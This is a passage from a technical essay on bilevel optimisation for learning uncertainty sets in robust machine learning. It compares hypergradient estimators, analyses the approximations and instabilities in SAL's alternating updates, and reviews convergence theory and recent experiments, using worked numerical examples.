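A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, far too many to store. But the formula requires only one vector, the solution $u$ of $Hu=R_\theta$, however many covariate weights there are. The conjugate gradient method finds $u$ using only products of $H$ with vectors, and automatic differentiation computes each product in a small multiple of the time a gradient takes. The memory required is that of a few copies of the model, plus whatever the adversary's part of $H$ requires.

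The number of products the method needs depends on the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the example, the two curvatures are 24.8 and 21.0, so a couple of iterations are enough. Without the penalty, the curvatures would be 4.8 and 1.0. In a large network, the smallest curvature is often close to zero or negative, and the system may have no useful solution. Adding a multiple of the identity to $H$ makes the system solvable but biases the result.

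Stopping the training early also biases the gradient. The derivation assumes that training has reached a solution where the training loss has zero gradient, which isn't true of a half-trained model. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, call this family of methods approximate implicit differentiation, and note that many analyses of gradient-based bilevel methods assume a strongly convex inner problem.

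### Unrolling the training steps

Unrolling treats training as a long formula and differentiates every step of it. For gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the derivative $Z_t=d\theta_t/dw$ follows the recursion

$$Z_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,Z_t-\eta\,G_{\theta w}(\theta_t,w).$$

When training converges, $Z_t$ approaches $-H^{-1}G_{\theta w}$, the same answer as before. After fewer steps, $Z_t$ is the exact derivative of the model that those steps produce, which may be what we want if training always stops at that point.

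The recursion can run forwards alongside training, which requires storing a matrix with one column for each weight that defines the set and computing one Hessian product per column at every step. It can also run backwards from the final model, which takes only a few times as much computation as training but requires storing the whole training path. For a model with a million four-byte parameters, the forward matrix for 20 weights takes 80 MB, while 10,000 stored steps take 40 GB. Storing the perturbed inputs from every ascent adds to the 40 GB.

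Many implementations save memory by differentiating only the last few steps. In the example, unrolling one step of size 0.01 from the trained model gives derivatives of −0.07 and +0.15, and unrolling ten gives −0.32 and +0.59. The one-step estimate is far too small, but it points in almost the same direction as the true gradient (cosine 0.998) because the curvature is similar in all directions.

With a penalty factor of 0.1 instead of 10, the curvatures are 5.0 and 1.2, and the direction of the one-step estimate is less accurate. The exact derivatives are −0.46 and +0.21, so $w_s$ has more than twice the effect of $w_v$, but the one-step estimate makes the two effects nearly equal, at a ratio of 1.14. The estimate also depends on the starting point. A single step from $\theta=0$ gives a derivative of exactly zero, because the penalty is flat there and the weights have no influence on the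 first step.

### Avoiding second derivatives

Other methods need only gradients. In one version, we train a second model on $G+\delta R$ for a small $\delta$. The extra term moves the model by about $-\delta H^{-1}R_\theta$, so the change in $G_w$ reveals the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dR}{dw}\approx\frac{G_w(\theta_\delta,w)-G_w(\theta^*,w)}{\delta}.$$

This takes one extra training run, however many weights there are. The run can start from the first model, so it is usually short. With $\delta=0.1$ the example gives −0.37 and +0.59, and with $\delta=0.01$ it gives −0.36 and +0.64. But a smaller $\delta$ magnifies training errors. At $\delta=0.01$, an error of 0.001 in $G_w$ becomes an error of 0.1 in the derivative.

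Qiu and colleagues go further and assume that the inner objective isn't available at all, only the solution that some external solver returns. Their method, LeGo-BiO, works on one outer parameter at a time:

1. Take the model trained at the previous weights.
2. Change a single weight to its current value, leave the others at their previous values, and obtain the model trained there.
3. Divide the difference between the two models by the change in the weight. This approximates one column of $d\theta^*/dw$.
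4. Multiply the column by the known gradient $R_\theta$, add any direct effect of the weight on $R$, and update that weight.

Changing all the weights at once would take fewer training runs but measure only their combined effect. In the example, raising both weights by 0.01 increases $R$ by about 0.003, which does not show that one should rise and the other fall.

Qiu and colleagues prove convergence without requiring strong convexity and report competitive results on three tasks, none of which involves learning an uncertainty set. With twenty covariate weights, their method needs twenty additional solutions per outer step. It also divides by each weight's change in the previous step, so every weight must have moved. Weights on unstable variables stay at 1 for many steps, so one would have to perturb them deliberately.

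The table compares the estimates in the example, where the exact values are −0.36 and +0.65.

| Method | $dR/dw_s$ | $dR/dw_v$ | Extra work for $d$ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | −0.36 | +0.65 | One system with $H$ |
| One unrolled step | −0.07 | +0.15 | One backward step |
| Ten unrolled steps | −0.32 | +0.59 | Ten backward steps |
| Second model, $\delta=0.1$ | −0.37 | +0.59 | One training run |
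| Second model, $\delta=0.01$ | −0.36 | +0.64 | One more precise training run |
| Retraining with each weight 1% higher | −0.36 | +0.65 | $d$ training runs |

### Differentiating a conic program

Many robust problems with linear models are cone programs, which minimise a linear function $c^\top u$ subject to $Au+r=b$, where the slack $r$ must lie in a convex cone $\mathcal K$. One example of $\mathcal K$ is the set of nonnegative vectors. Another is the second-order cone, the set of vectors whose first entry is at least the Euclidean norm of the remaining entries, which can express the norm penalties that arise from Wasserstein balls. The uncertainty set's parameters enter the program through $A$, $b$ and $c$.

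A solution consists of $u$, $r$ and a vector of multipliers $\mu$. The optimality conditions require $r^\top\mu=0$, which is awkward to differentiate. Ohnemus and colleagues use a standard reformulation that replaces both vectors with their difference $q=\mu-r$. Projecting $q$ onto the dual cone gives $\mu$, and subtracting $q$ from the projection gives $r$. For a single inequality, $q=3$ means the constraint binds with multiplier 3, and $q=-2$ means it has a slack of 2. The optimality conditions then become one system of equations in $u$ and $q$, to which implicit differentiation applies.

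The backward version solves one linear system for any number of set parameters, but the system grows with the data. In the formulation of regression with absolute error, each training example adds three unknowns. With 20 examples and one input there are 69 unknowns, and with 2,000 examples and ten inputs there are 6,045. The result is accurate because conic solvers reach high precision. The size is manageable for small tabular data, but neural networks don't fit the conic format.

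Ohnemus and colleagues may not need to differentiate the whole solution for their own objective. They minimise the worst-case loss, so by the envelope theorem the multipliers from the solver already determine the derivative of that part. They use the same theorem for the coverage penalty, which involves the transport distance between each bootstrap resample and the training data. The derivative of this distance is found by solving for the best transport plan, holding it fixed and differentiating the costs. For example, if the plan moves half the probability by 2 in a variable with weight $w_j$, the distance is $0.5\,(2w_j)^2=2w_j^2$ and its derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $4w_j$. Differentiating the whole solution becomes necessary when the outer objective differs from the inner one, as the loss gap does.

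### Kinks in the trained model

Implicit differentiation assumed a smooth solution, but robust training often returns coefficients that are exactly zero. Take one variable and a ball of radius 1, and suppose training minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-0.5)^2+|\theta|/w$. The solution is

$$\theta^*(w)=\max\{0,\;0.5-1/w\}.$$

The coefficient is zero for $w$ below 2, so its derivative there is also zero. Just above 2 the derivative is 0.25, so the coefficient is not differentiable at $w=2$.

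A conservative Jacobian fills this gap by assigning a set of values to every point. In the example, the set at $w=2$ can contain all numbers from 0 to 0.25. Along any reasonably smooth path, each value in the set, multiplied by the speed of the path, must give the correct rate of change at almost every moment. The values at the kink meet this condition because a path can only cross the kink in an instant or rest there at zero speed. The conservative Jacobian equals the ordinary derivative almost everywhere. It also obeys the chain rule, so a program can pick any element of each set and use it as it would an ordinary derivative.

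Ohnemus and colleagues use a version of the implicit function theorem for such Jacobians. It covers the functions common in optimisation if the inner solution is unique and every matrix the formula might have to invert is invertible. The inner solution is not unique when the model has more parameters than examples, unless a penalty picks out one solution.

Their convergence theorem guarantees only a critical point, where the set of derivatives contains zero. In the one-variable example, every $w$ below 2 meets this condition. If the variable is stable and useful, its weight should rise above 2, but descent from $w=1$ never changes it. The same happens to all the weights when the radius is above the threshold at which Stefansson and colleagues' robust model becomes zero, so it seems wise to start learning from a small set. SAL's quadratic penalty with absolute error avoids the problem.

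The outer objective has kinks too, wherever a different environment becomes the worst one.

### Differentiable DRO layers

In *Differentiable Distributionally Robust Optimization Layers*, Ma, Ning and Du (2024) packaged conic differentiation as a reusable neural network layer, which they describe as the first generic one of its kind. An earlier method for portfolios assumed a particular structure for the forecast errors.

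In their set-up, a network reads a context and predicts the parameters of an uncertainty set. The layer solves the robust problem for that set and outputs a decision, and the loss of the decision on the actual outcome trains the network. The sets contain all distributions $Q$ on a given support that satisfy

$$\mathbb E_Q[g_i(Z,a_i)]\le\sigma_i\qquad\text{for every }i,$$

where the network predicts $a_i$ and $\sigma_i$. With $g(z,a)=(z-a)^2$, for example, the network predicts a centre and a limit on the mean squared distance from it. Ma and colleagues show that the worst-case expected cost is a second-order cone program under suitable conditions, and they extend the approach to Wasserstein sets in an appendix.

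Ma and colleagues also treat decisions with yes-or-no parts, such as whether to open a warehouse. Small changes to the uncertainty set usually leave such a decision unchanged and occasionally flip it, so its derivative is zero or undefined. They therefore differentiate only the continuous part through the cone program. For the discrete part, they replace the training loss with a smooth substitute built from an energy-based model, which assigns each feasible decision a probability based on its objective value. They estimate the gradient of this substitute by random sampling.

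According to their theorem, the continuous decision is differentiable in the set's parameters. Ohnemus and colleagues rightly object that this overlooks kinks, since a decision with a lower limit has a kink wherever the limit starts to bind. In practice the solver rarely lands exactly on a kink, and flat regions like the one in the previous example are a bigger worry.

### SAL's three factors

SAL doesn't solve a linear system. Liu and colleagues split the hypergradient into three factors and build two of them from quantities they accumulate during training:

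$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial w}\approx\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}\cdot\Big(-\varepsilon_\theta\sum_t\hat L_{\theta\tilde x}\Big)\cdot\Big(-2\varepsilon_x\lambda\sum_k\operatorname{Diag}(\tilde x_k-x)\Big).$$

Here $\hat L$ is the training loss on the perturbed inputs $\tilde x$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_x$ are the step sizes for the model and the inputs. To see what the formula leaves out, we can differentiate SAL's own update rules. The exact recursions are

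$$\frac{d\tilde x_{k+1}}{dw}=\big[I+\varepsilon_x(\ell_{xx}-2\lambda W^2)\big]\frac{d\tilde x_k}{dw}+\varepsilon_x\ell_{x\theta}\frac{d\theta_t}{dw}-4\varepsilon_x\lambda\operatorname{Diag}\big(w\odot(\tilde x_k-x)\big),$$

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dw}=\big[I-\varepsilon_\theta\hat L_{\theta\theta}\big]\frac{d\theta_t}{dw}-\varepsilon_\theta\hat L_{\theta\tilde x}\frac{d\tilde x}{dw}.$$

SAL replaces both square brackets with the identity. This drops the curvature of the training loss from the second recursion, so the estimate contains a multiple of the identity where the exact formula has the inverse Hessian. In the two-environment example, dropping the curvature while unrolling ten steps gives ten times the one-step estimate, −0.69 and +1.46. The direction is still good there, but it would be worse with a weaker penalty.

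SAL also drops the term with $\ell_{x\theta}$, which accounts for how a change in the model alters the adversary's perturbations. Finally, it multiplies two separate sums, whereas the exact recursion pairs each model step with its own perturbed inputs.

#### The missing factor

The last term of the first recursion has another discrepancy. SAL's cost has the weights inside the square, so its gradient in $\tilde x_j$ is $2w_j^2(\tilde x_j-x_j)$, whose derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $4w_j(\tilde x_j-x_j)$. Liu and colleagues' formula has $2(\tilde x_j-x_j)$, which is smaller by a factor of $2w_j$. It would be correct if the weights were outside the square, so the formula probably belongs to that version of the cost. The conference version has the same mismatch.

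At the start, when all weights are 1, the missing factor is 2 for every variable and only changes the effective step size. Later it differs between variables. It also interacts with the dropped term $-2\lambda W^2$, which pulls each perturbed input back towards the original.

The table shows this for a linear model with absolute error, one coefficient fixed at 1, $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon_x=0.1$. Each entry is the derivative of the perturbed input with respect to its weight, for an example the adversary moves upwards.

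| Ascent steps | Exact, $w=1$ | SAL, $w=1$ | Exact, $w=2$ | SAL, $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| 50 | −1.00 | −4.50 | −0.13 | −1.22 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −9.50 | −0.13 | −2.47 |

SAL underestimates the derivative after a short ascent and overestimates it after a long one. Both errors are larger for variables with high weights. During a long ascent, the estimate keeps growing even after the perturbed input has stopped moving. The text of the longer paper mentions average gradients, but its formulas use sums. Averaging would stop the growth, but the errors would still differ between variables. The signs are right in every case, which may be why the algorithm still works on the simulated data.

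### SAL's accuracy test

Liu and colleagues tested the estimate by comparing how much $R$ decreased after a step along it and after a step of the same size in a random direction. Over 1,000 runs, the step along the estimate decreased $R$ more 99.4% of the time. They conclude that the approximation is highly precise.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of weights. For a small step, the decrease in $R$ is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the true gradient. In many dimensions, almost all random directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient, so even an estimate with a small cosine can reduce $R$ more than most of them do. If the estimate has about the same quality in every run, a score of 99.4% corresponds to the following cosines.

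| Number of weights | Cosine with the true gradient | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9998 | 1° |
| 10 | 0.72 | 44° |
| 128 | 0.22 | 77° |

The paper doesn't state which dataset the test used or how many weights it had. The toy data have two inputs, and the main simulations have ten. With ten inputs, a step along the estimated gradient would achieve about 72% of the decrease from an equal step along the true gradient. The estimate is therefore good enough for descent but not very precise.

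The conference version also trains SAL on coloured digits, with 128 network features as covariates. A score of 99.4% there could still come with a poor gradient estimate. SAL classified 57% of the test images correctly, compared with 51% for invariant risk minimisation, 48% for the ordinary ball and 8.5% for ordinary training. Guessing gives 50%. How much of SAL's remaining error comes from the gradient can't be determined from these figures.

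Retraining once at the current weights, and once for each of the ten weights with that weight raised slightly, would have been more informative and taken less compute. These eleven runs give nearly the whole gradient, from which one can compute the cosine directly. Repeating the test late in training, when some weights are large, would also show whether the missing factor matters in practice.

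## Why the alternating updates become unstable and what steadies them

Training can be unstable even when the hypergradient is exact. A method such as SAL updates the perturbed inputs, the model and the covariate weights in turn, and each update relies on the other two having nearly settled. If they haven't, the loss can explode, the covariate weights can oscillate, or two runs of the same program can return different uncertainty sets. Small examples reproduce each failure, and most are easy to fix.

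### An adversary with no limit

With squared error, SAL's adversary can raise the loss without bound if the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ is below a certain limit. To derive this limit, take a linear model and an example with residual $r=y-\theta^\top x$, and let $S=\sum_j\theta_j^2/w_j^2$.

1. By moving the inputs, the adversary can change the residual by any amount $u$. The cheapest way to do this has a transport cost of $u^2/S$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
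2. The adversary therefore maximises $(r+u)^2-\lambda u^2/S$.
3. If $\lambda>S$, this function has a single peak at $u=rS/(\lambda-S)$, where its value is

$$r^2\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-S}.$$

If $\lambda\le S$, the loss outgrows the cost and there is no maximum. With $\theta=(2,1)$, $\lambda=4$ and both weights at 1, $S$ is 5 and the worst-case loss is infinite. Raising the first weight to 4 reduces $S$ to 1.25, and the worst-case loss becomes $1.45\,r^2$. The condition $\lambda>S$ is the linear case of the requirement by Sinha and colleagues that the multiplier exceed the curvature of the loss. Doubling the coefficients quadruples $S$, so a multiplier that is large enough early in training can be too small later.

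The computed loss stays finite even when the ascent diverges, because the program stops after a set number of ascent steps. In the diverging case, with an ascent step size of 0.1, the residual grows to 8 times its original size after 5 steps, 27 times after 10 and 188 times after 20. The measured worst-case loss then depends mostly on when the ascent stops. A good test for this is to double the number of ascent steps on a few batches and see whether the loss changes much.

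For linear models, one can fix the radius $\rho$ and recompute the multiplier in every round. If $e$ is the root mean squared residual, minimising $\lambda\rho+e^2\lambda/(\lambda-S)$ gives

$$\lambda=S+e\sqrt{S/\rho},$$

which always exceeds $S$. With $S=5$, $e=1$ and $\rho=0.01$, it is 27.4. Neural networks have no such formula. One can start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it only while the doubling test passes, or keep the perturbed inputs within the range of the data. The second option makes the worst case finite, but the adversary may then push many inputs to the edge of that range.

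Another remedy is to make the adversary random. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) adds an entropy term of strength $\varepsilon$ to the transport cost. The program then takes gradient steps with added noise to draw inputs from a distribution that favours high losses, instead of searching for the single worst input. This converges without strong concavity if, for example, the loss or its slope is bounded.

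Squared error has neither property, and the random version also diverges if the multiplier is too small. For a bounded loss, the guarantee can also be very weak, because the constant that governs the sampling speed contains the factor $e^{-4B/(\lambda\varepsilon)}$, where $B$ is the range of the loss. With $B=1$ and $\lambda\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about $4\times10^{-18}$.

### Steps that circle the solution

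Min-max training can fail even when every quantity is finite. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise the product $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The solution is $(0,0)$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step is perpendicular to the direction of the solution, so the iterates circle the solution and drift outwards. With $\eta=0.1$, their distance from it grows by a factor of $1.01^{500}\approx145$ in 1,000 steps. A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. In a training log, the loss oscillates regularly, and the oscillations slowly get larger.

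If the second player uses the first player's new position, their distance from the solution stays within a few per cent of its starting value. They never reach the solution, but if they start at distance 1, their average position over 1,000 steps lies within about 0.03 of it. Averaging works much less well when the players move simultaneously, because the swings keep growing. In this example, a look-ahead step makes the players converge. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. After 1,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting value.

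Curvature in the second player's objective also steadies the updates. If that player maximises $xy-\tfrac\mu2y^2$, simultaneous steps converge in this example for any $\mu$ between $\eta$ and 2. The transport penalty provides such curvature when $\lambda$ is large enough. In group DRO, however, the adversary's objective $\sum_g q_gL_g$ is linear in the group weights $q$, just as $xy$ is linear in $y$. Shen and colleagues therefore subtract $\tfrac\nu2\sum_g(q_g-1/G)^2$ from it, where $G$ is the number of groups. With two groups, the weight on the first becomes $\tfrac12+(L_1-L_2)/(2\nu)$, clipped to $[0,1]$. If $\nu=0.1$ and the losses differ by 0.02, the group with the higher loss gets weight 0.6 and the other gets 0.4.

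SAL avoids most of the rotation by starting each ascent from the original inputs, so its adversary responds to the current model. Carrying the perturbed inputs over from round to round saves computation but brings the rotation back.

Running the adversary for many steps against a fixed model can also cause problems. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (Liang, 2022) studies an adversary that moves the inputs while the true relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed. In linear regression, the adversary moves the inputs towards the direction in which the model is wrong, which makes the next fit very informative. In logistic classification, it moves them towards the points that are hardest to learn from, and learning gets stuck. These results assume fresh outcomes at the new inputs, whereas SAL keeps the old ones, so even the benefit in regression may not carry over.

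### Updating the set against a half-trained model

Retraining the model after every change to the uncertainty set takes a lot of computation, so most implementations run only a few inner steps, starting from the previous model. The hypergradient is then computed from a model that has not fully adjusted to earlier changes, and this error adds to the bias from truncating gradients.

Suppose the set has a single parameter $s$, the inner loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-s)^2$, and $R=\tfrac12\theta^2$. The trained model is then $\theta=s$, the hypergradient is $\theta$, and the best value of $s$ is 0. Both $s$ and $\theta$ start at 1, and the outer step size is 1.5. With full retraining, $s$ converges quickly, going from 1 to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. With a single inner step of size 0.1 per round, $s$ goes to −0.5, −1.78, −2.66 and −3.05 before it turns back, because $\theta$ stays positive long after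 $s$ has passed zero and the hypergradient keeps moving $s$ further from 0.

A smaller outer step or more inner steps can prevent this. If a fraction $a$ of the model's error remains after the inner steps, $s$ approaches 0 without oscillating as long as the outer step is below $(1-\sqrt a)/(1+\sqrt a)$. The table shows this limit and how far the model lags behind a target that moves by the same amount every round.

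| Inner steps per round | Error remaining, $a$ | Largest outer step without swings | Lag, in rounds of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.026 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Full retraining | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These figures assume a warm start, so each round continues from the previous model. Starting from scratch would leave a much larger error after the same number of steps. Following a moving target is also central to the theory. *A Nearly Optimal Single Loop Algorithm for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) treats the inner updates as learning from a slowly drifting distribution, and the convergence proof in *Single-loop approaches to nonsmooth bilevel optimisation* (2026) relies on an "inner tracking property".

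Overshooting does more damage to covariate weights than to $s$. In SAL's penalty, the effect of a weight on the trained model falls as $1/w^3$. If a lagging model pushes the weight of an unstable variable up to 10, the gradient that should bring it down is about a thousand times weaker than at a weight of 1.

### A worst pair that keeps changing

The loss gap in $R$ depends only on the current worst pair of environments, so its gradient and the hypergradient both jump when a different pair becomes the worst, or when the two environments switch which one has the higher loss.

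The two-environment example with strengths 1 and −0.5 shows how this affects gradient descent. With the coefficient on the stable variable fixed at 1 and $\alpha=1$, gradient descent adjusts only $\theta_v$, the coefficient on the unstable variable. The best value is 0, where the losses are equal. The slope of $R$ is +1.25 just above zero and −1.75 just below it. Starting from 0.05 with a step size of 0.1, $\theta_v$ ends in a repeating cycle of five values between −0.09 and 0.17. Their average is 0.05, so averaging helps but leaves an error, which a step size that shrinks over time removes.

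With many environments, the switching can be close to random. Once a model performs about equally well in all environments, sampling noise decides which pair has the largest gap. In the log, the worst pair then changes almost every round while $R$ hardly improves.

A smoothed maximum replaces the jump in slope with a gradual change. For two environments whose losses differ by $\Delta$, one can replace $|\Delta|$ with $\Delta^2/(2\nu)$ when $|\Delta|$ is below $\nu$, and with $|\Delta|-\nu/2$ otherwise. With $\nu=0.5$, the descent above converges to $\theta_v=0.036$. With $\nu=0.1$, the solution is 0.010, which is closer to the true one, but the slope changes so fast that the step size must be below about 0.08. For more environments, a common smoothed maximum is $\frac1\beta\log\sum_e e^{\beta L_e}$, which exceeds the largest of $m$ losses by at most $(\log m)/\beta$. Smoothing both the largest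 and the smallest loss makes the gap between them smooth.

Constraints in the inner problem create kinks too. Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025) smooth these in *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* by adding a small random linear term to the inner loss and averaging over it. This changes the outer objective by at most a constant times the size of the term, divided by the inner problem's minimum curvature.

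This helps near a kink but not on a wide plateau. In the earlier one-variable example, a random term of size up to 0.1 smooths the kink at a weight of 2, but the coefficient stays at zero for all weights below 1.67, so descent starting from a weight of 1 would still not move.

### Weights that never stop growing

Liu and colleagues set no upper limit on the covariate weights, and the weight on a stable variable usually has no finite optimum. With an exact hypergradient and a constant step size, such a weight grows like the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many steps. Optimisers such as Adam remove this slowdown because they rescale each gradient by its recent size.

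Growing weights can make the ascent diverge. With absolute error, each ascent step multiplies an input's distance from its final position by $1-2\varepsilon_x\lambda w_j^2$, where $\varepsilon_x$ is the step size. This distance grows once the weight exceeds $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon_x\lambda}$, which is about 3.2 for $\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon_x=0.1$. With these values, the factor is 0.2 at a weight of 2, and the ascent converges quickly. At a weight of 4 the factor is −2.2, so the input jumps back and forth by ever larger amounts, and the best-protected variable becomes the most perturbed.

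An upper limit on the weights fixes the drift if the ascent step is small enough for that limit. Many programs store the logarithm of each weight rather than the weight itself, which keeps the weights positive and makes every step a relative change. On its own, this makes the drift worse, because the weight grows like the square root of the number of steps. Logarithmic weights also need a limit or a small penalty on their size.

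A neater solution is to learn $v_j=1/w_j^2$, which lies between 0 and 1. Full protection is then $v_j=0$, a value the algorithm can reach. In the two-environment example with the stable variable fully protected, $R$ rises by about 2.6 per unit of that variable's $v_j$, so descent reaches zero and stays there. If the protection later turns out to be a mistake, the gradient at zero is still large enough to undo it. The same quantity also repairs the ascent:

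$$\tilde x_j\leftarrow\tilde x_j+\varepsilon_x\Big[v_j\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\tilde x_j}-2\lambda(\tilde x_j-x_j)\Big].$$

With absolute error, every variable now approaches its final position at the same rate, whatever its weight. Setting the largest $v_j$ to 1 is the same as SAL's rule that the smallest weight equals 1. None of this prevents set collapse, which depends on the outer objective.

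### Several models that fit equally well

The notation $\theta^*(w)$ makes sense only if training has one solution. Suppose the outcome equals the input $x_1$, and a second input $x_2$ always has the same value as $x_1$ in the hospital used for training. Then every model whose coefficients add up to 1 fits the training data perfectly. In a second hospital, used only in the outer objective, $x_2$ equals $-x_1$. If the inputs have variance 1, a model with coefficient $\theta_2$ on $x_2$ has a squared error of $4\theta_2^2$ there. This error is 0 for $(1,0)$, 1 for $(0.5,0.5)$, and arbitrarily large for other models that fit the training data perfectly.

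Without any robustness, the value of the outer objective is therefore ambiguous. The optimistic version of the bilevel problem assumes that training returns the solution best for the outer objective, and the pessimistic version assumes that it returns the worst. Here the optimistic value is 0 with or without protection against changes in $x_2$, so optimistic tuning does not favour protection. The pessimistic value is unbounded without protection. With even a small penalty on $\theta_2$ alone, training has the single solution $(1,0)$ and both values are then 0, so pessimistic tuning favours protection.

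Ustun, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning Through Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, show that the optimistic value is at most the pessimistic value, which is at most the worst case for the settings that optimistic tuning selects. They tested linear classifiers with 10 validation examples and training sets of different sizes, averaging over ten random splits. With 5 training examples, the optimistically tuned models did hardly better than guessing. The pessimistically tuned models did much better, and their accuracy depended little on the size of the training set.

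This is decent evidence for very small samples, but the exact method solves a harder problem than ordinary tuning. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) proposes a gradient method. A rough substitute is to train from several random starts and use the highest $R$.

The usual symptom of instability is that runs with different random starts reach similar training losses but different covariate weights. Warm starts can hide this, because each run stays near the solution it found first. Adding weight decay, a penalty on the squared coefficients, gives a convex inner problem a single solution. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) points out that if this solution also changes at a limited rate, the bilevel problem reduces locally to minimising one ordinary function.

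The penalty mustn't be too small, though. Shen and colleagues bound how fast the trained model can change with the settings, and their bound grows like $1/\mu^2+1/(\mu\nu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the lowest weight decay allowed and $\nu$ the lowest smoothing coefficient. Reducing both from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this expression from about 1,100 to about a million.

### What the convergence theory assumes

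Convergence proofs differ mainly in how they schedule the inner and outer updates.

| Scheme | Schedule | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Double-loop | Solve the inner problem to a set accuracy before each outer step | An inner problem that the algorithm can solve reliably, usually a strongly convex one |
| Two-timescale | One step each, with an outer step that becomes much smaller than the inner step | Strongly convex inner problem, Lipschitz derivatives, noise with bounded variance |
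| Single-loop | One step each, often with fixed step sizes | The same, with a very small outer step |
| Penalty method | Turn the inner min-max problem into a penalty and solve one larger min-max problem | Inner problem convex in the model and concave in the adversary |

*Distribution-Aware Robust Bilevel Optimization* (Li, Xuan and Carbone, 2026) extends the two-timescale theory to noise with infinite variance by clipping large inner gradients. Its bound on the squared gradient falls like $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps if the variance is finite. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the bound falls like $T^{-1/5}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps. The step-size exponents printed in the theorem are probably swapped, because they make the outer step shrink more slowly than the inner one when it should shrink faster.

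For single-loop methods, the permitted outer step size depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. *Sharper Analysis of Single-Loop Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) relaxes the limit from order $\kappa^{-6}$ to $\kappa^{-5}$ and presents this as partial support for taking only one or a few inner steps. That support is weak when $\kappa$ is large, because at $\kappa=100$ the new limit is still of order $10^{-10}$.

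In Wang's setting, the adversary solves the inner problem, and no uncertainty set is learned. The double-loop version needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, and the single-loop version needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ updates. The single-loop result in effect assumes infinitely many sampled inputs.

Shen and colleagues use the penalty method. In a min-max problem, the worst-case loss of any model is at least as high as the lowest loss attainable against any fixed choice of group weights, and the two are equal only at the solution. They add the difference between these two losses to the outer objective as a penalty, which avoids computing the hypergradient and the inverse Hessian. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) formulates the tuning of a robust learner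 in a similar way, with an outer problem that minimises the average loss on the worst validation cases.

Neural networks violate most of these assumptions. Their training loss isn't convex and usually has many solutions and directions of zero curvature, so $\kappa$ isn't defined. ReLU activations have kinks, so the gradients aren't Lipschitz continuous. The adversary's problem is strongly concave only if $\lambda$ exceeds a curvature that is unknown and changes during training.

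Shen and colleagues train only the last layer in their inner problem, which keeps it convex. They note that no algorithm yet exists for the more general non-convex inner problem they would like to solve. *A Single-Loop Bilevel Deep Learning Method for Optimal Control of Obstacle Problems* (2026) assumes only a smooth inner loss whose negative curvature is bounded, which smooth networks can satisfy but ReLU networks cannot. A linear model with weight decay, a smoothed gap and a safe $\lambda$ seems the best place to start, because the standard assumptions are realistic there.

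### Recent experiments

Li and colleagues compared several ways of handling rare, very large gradients. Their own method, quantile clipping, records the sizes of recent inner gradients and shortens any gradient above a chosen quantile, by default the 80th percentile. The table shows two of their tests. The first is a synthetic bilevel problem with large disturbances in 15% of the inner gradients. The second is a zero-sum game, run five times, with gradient disturbances of 50 times the normal size. The loss at the game's solution is 0.

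| Method | Synthetic: final loss | Synthetic: fluctuation | Game: final loss | Game: fluctuation | Game: largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain two-timescale updates | 2.012 | 0.538 | 2.13 ± 4.36 | 2.20 | 22.45 |
| Moving average of gradients | 1.599 | 0.046 | 0.97 ± 1.22 | 1.50 | 12.85 |
| Steps scaled by gradient size | 1.604 | 0.005 | −0.01 ± 0.20 | 0.26 | 7.03 |
| Clipping at a fixed size | 1.621 | 0.011 | −0.02 ± 0.20 | 0.25 | 7.03 |
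| Quantile clipping | 1.545 | 0.003 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.16 | 6.24 |

Limiting the gradients clearly helps, and a moving average alone is not enough, because one huge gradient stays in the average for many steps. The advantage of the quantile over a fixed limit is less certain. In the game, the fixed limit ended closer to the solution, but the differences were well within the variation between runs. Scaling every step by the gradient size can give worse results than plain updates. In a simulated landing task, it reached a loss of −5.8, while plain updates and quantile clipping both reached −25.7 (lower is better).

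On handwritten digits with unequal class sizes, quantile clipping had the lowest final loss, 0.206 against 0.268 for the next best method. It also had the largest fluctuation of all six methods, 0.032 against at most 0.005 for the others. The figures for the largest jump in that test are too doubtful to use. Four of the six match those of the landing task to three decimals, and five of the six error margins match those of the synthetic test, which looks like a copying error.

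Quantile clipping added about 3% to the computing time on a clothing-image task. It clips only the inner gradients, so it does not reduce a jump in the hypergradient. For learned covariate weights, one would have to clip the outer gradient as well.

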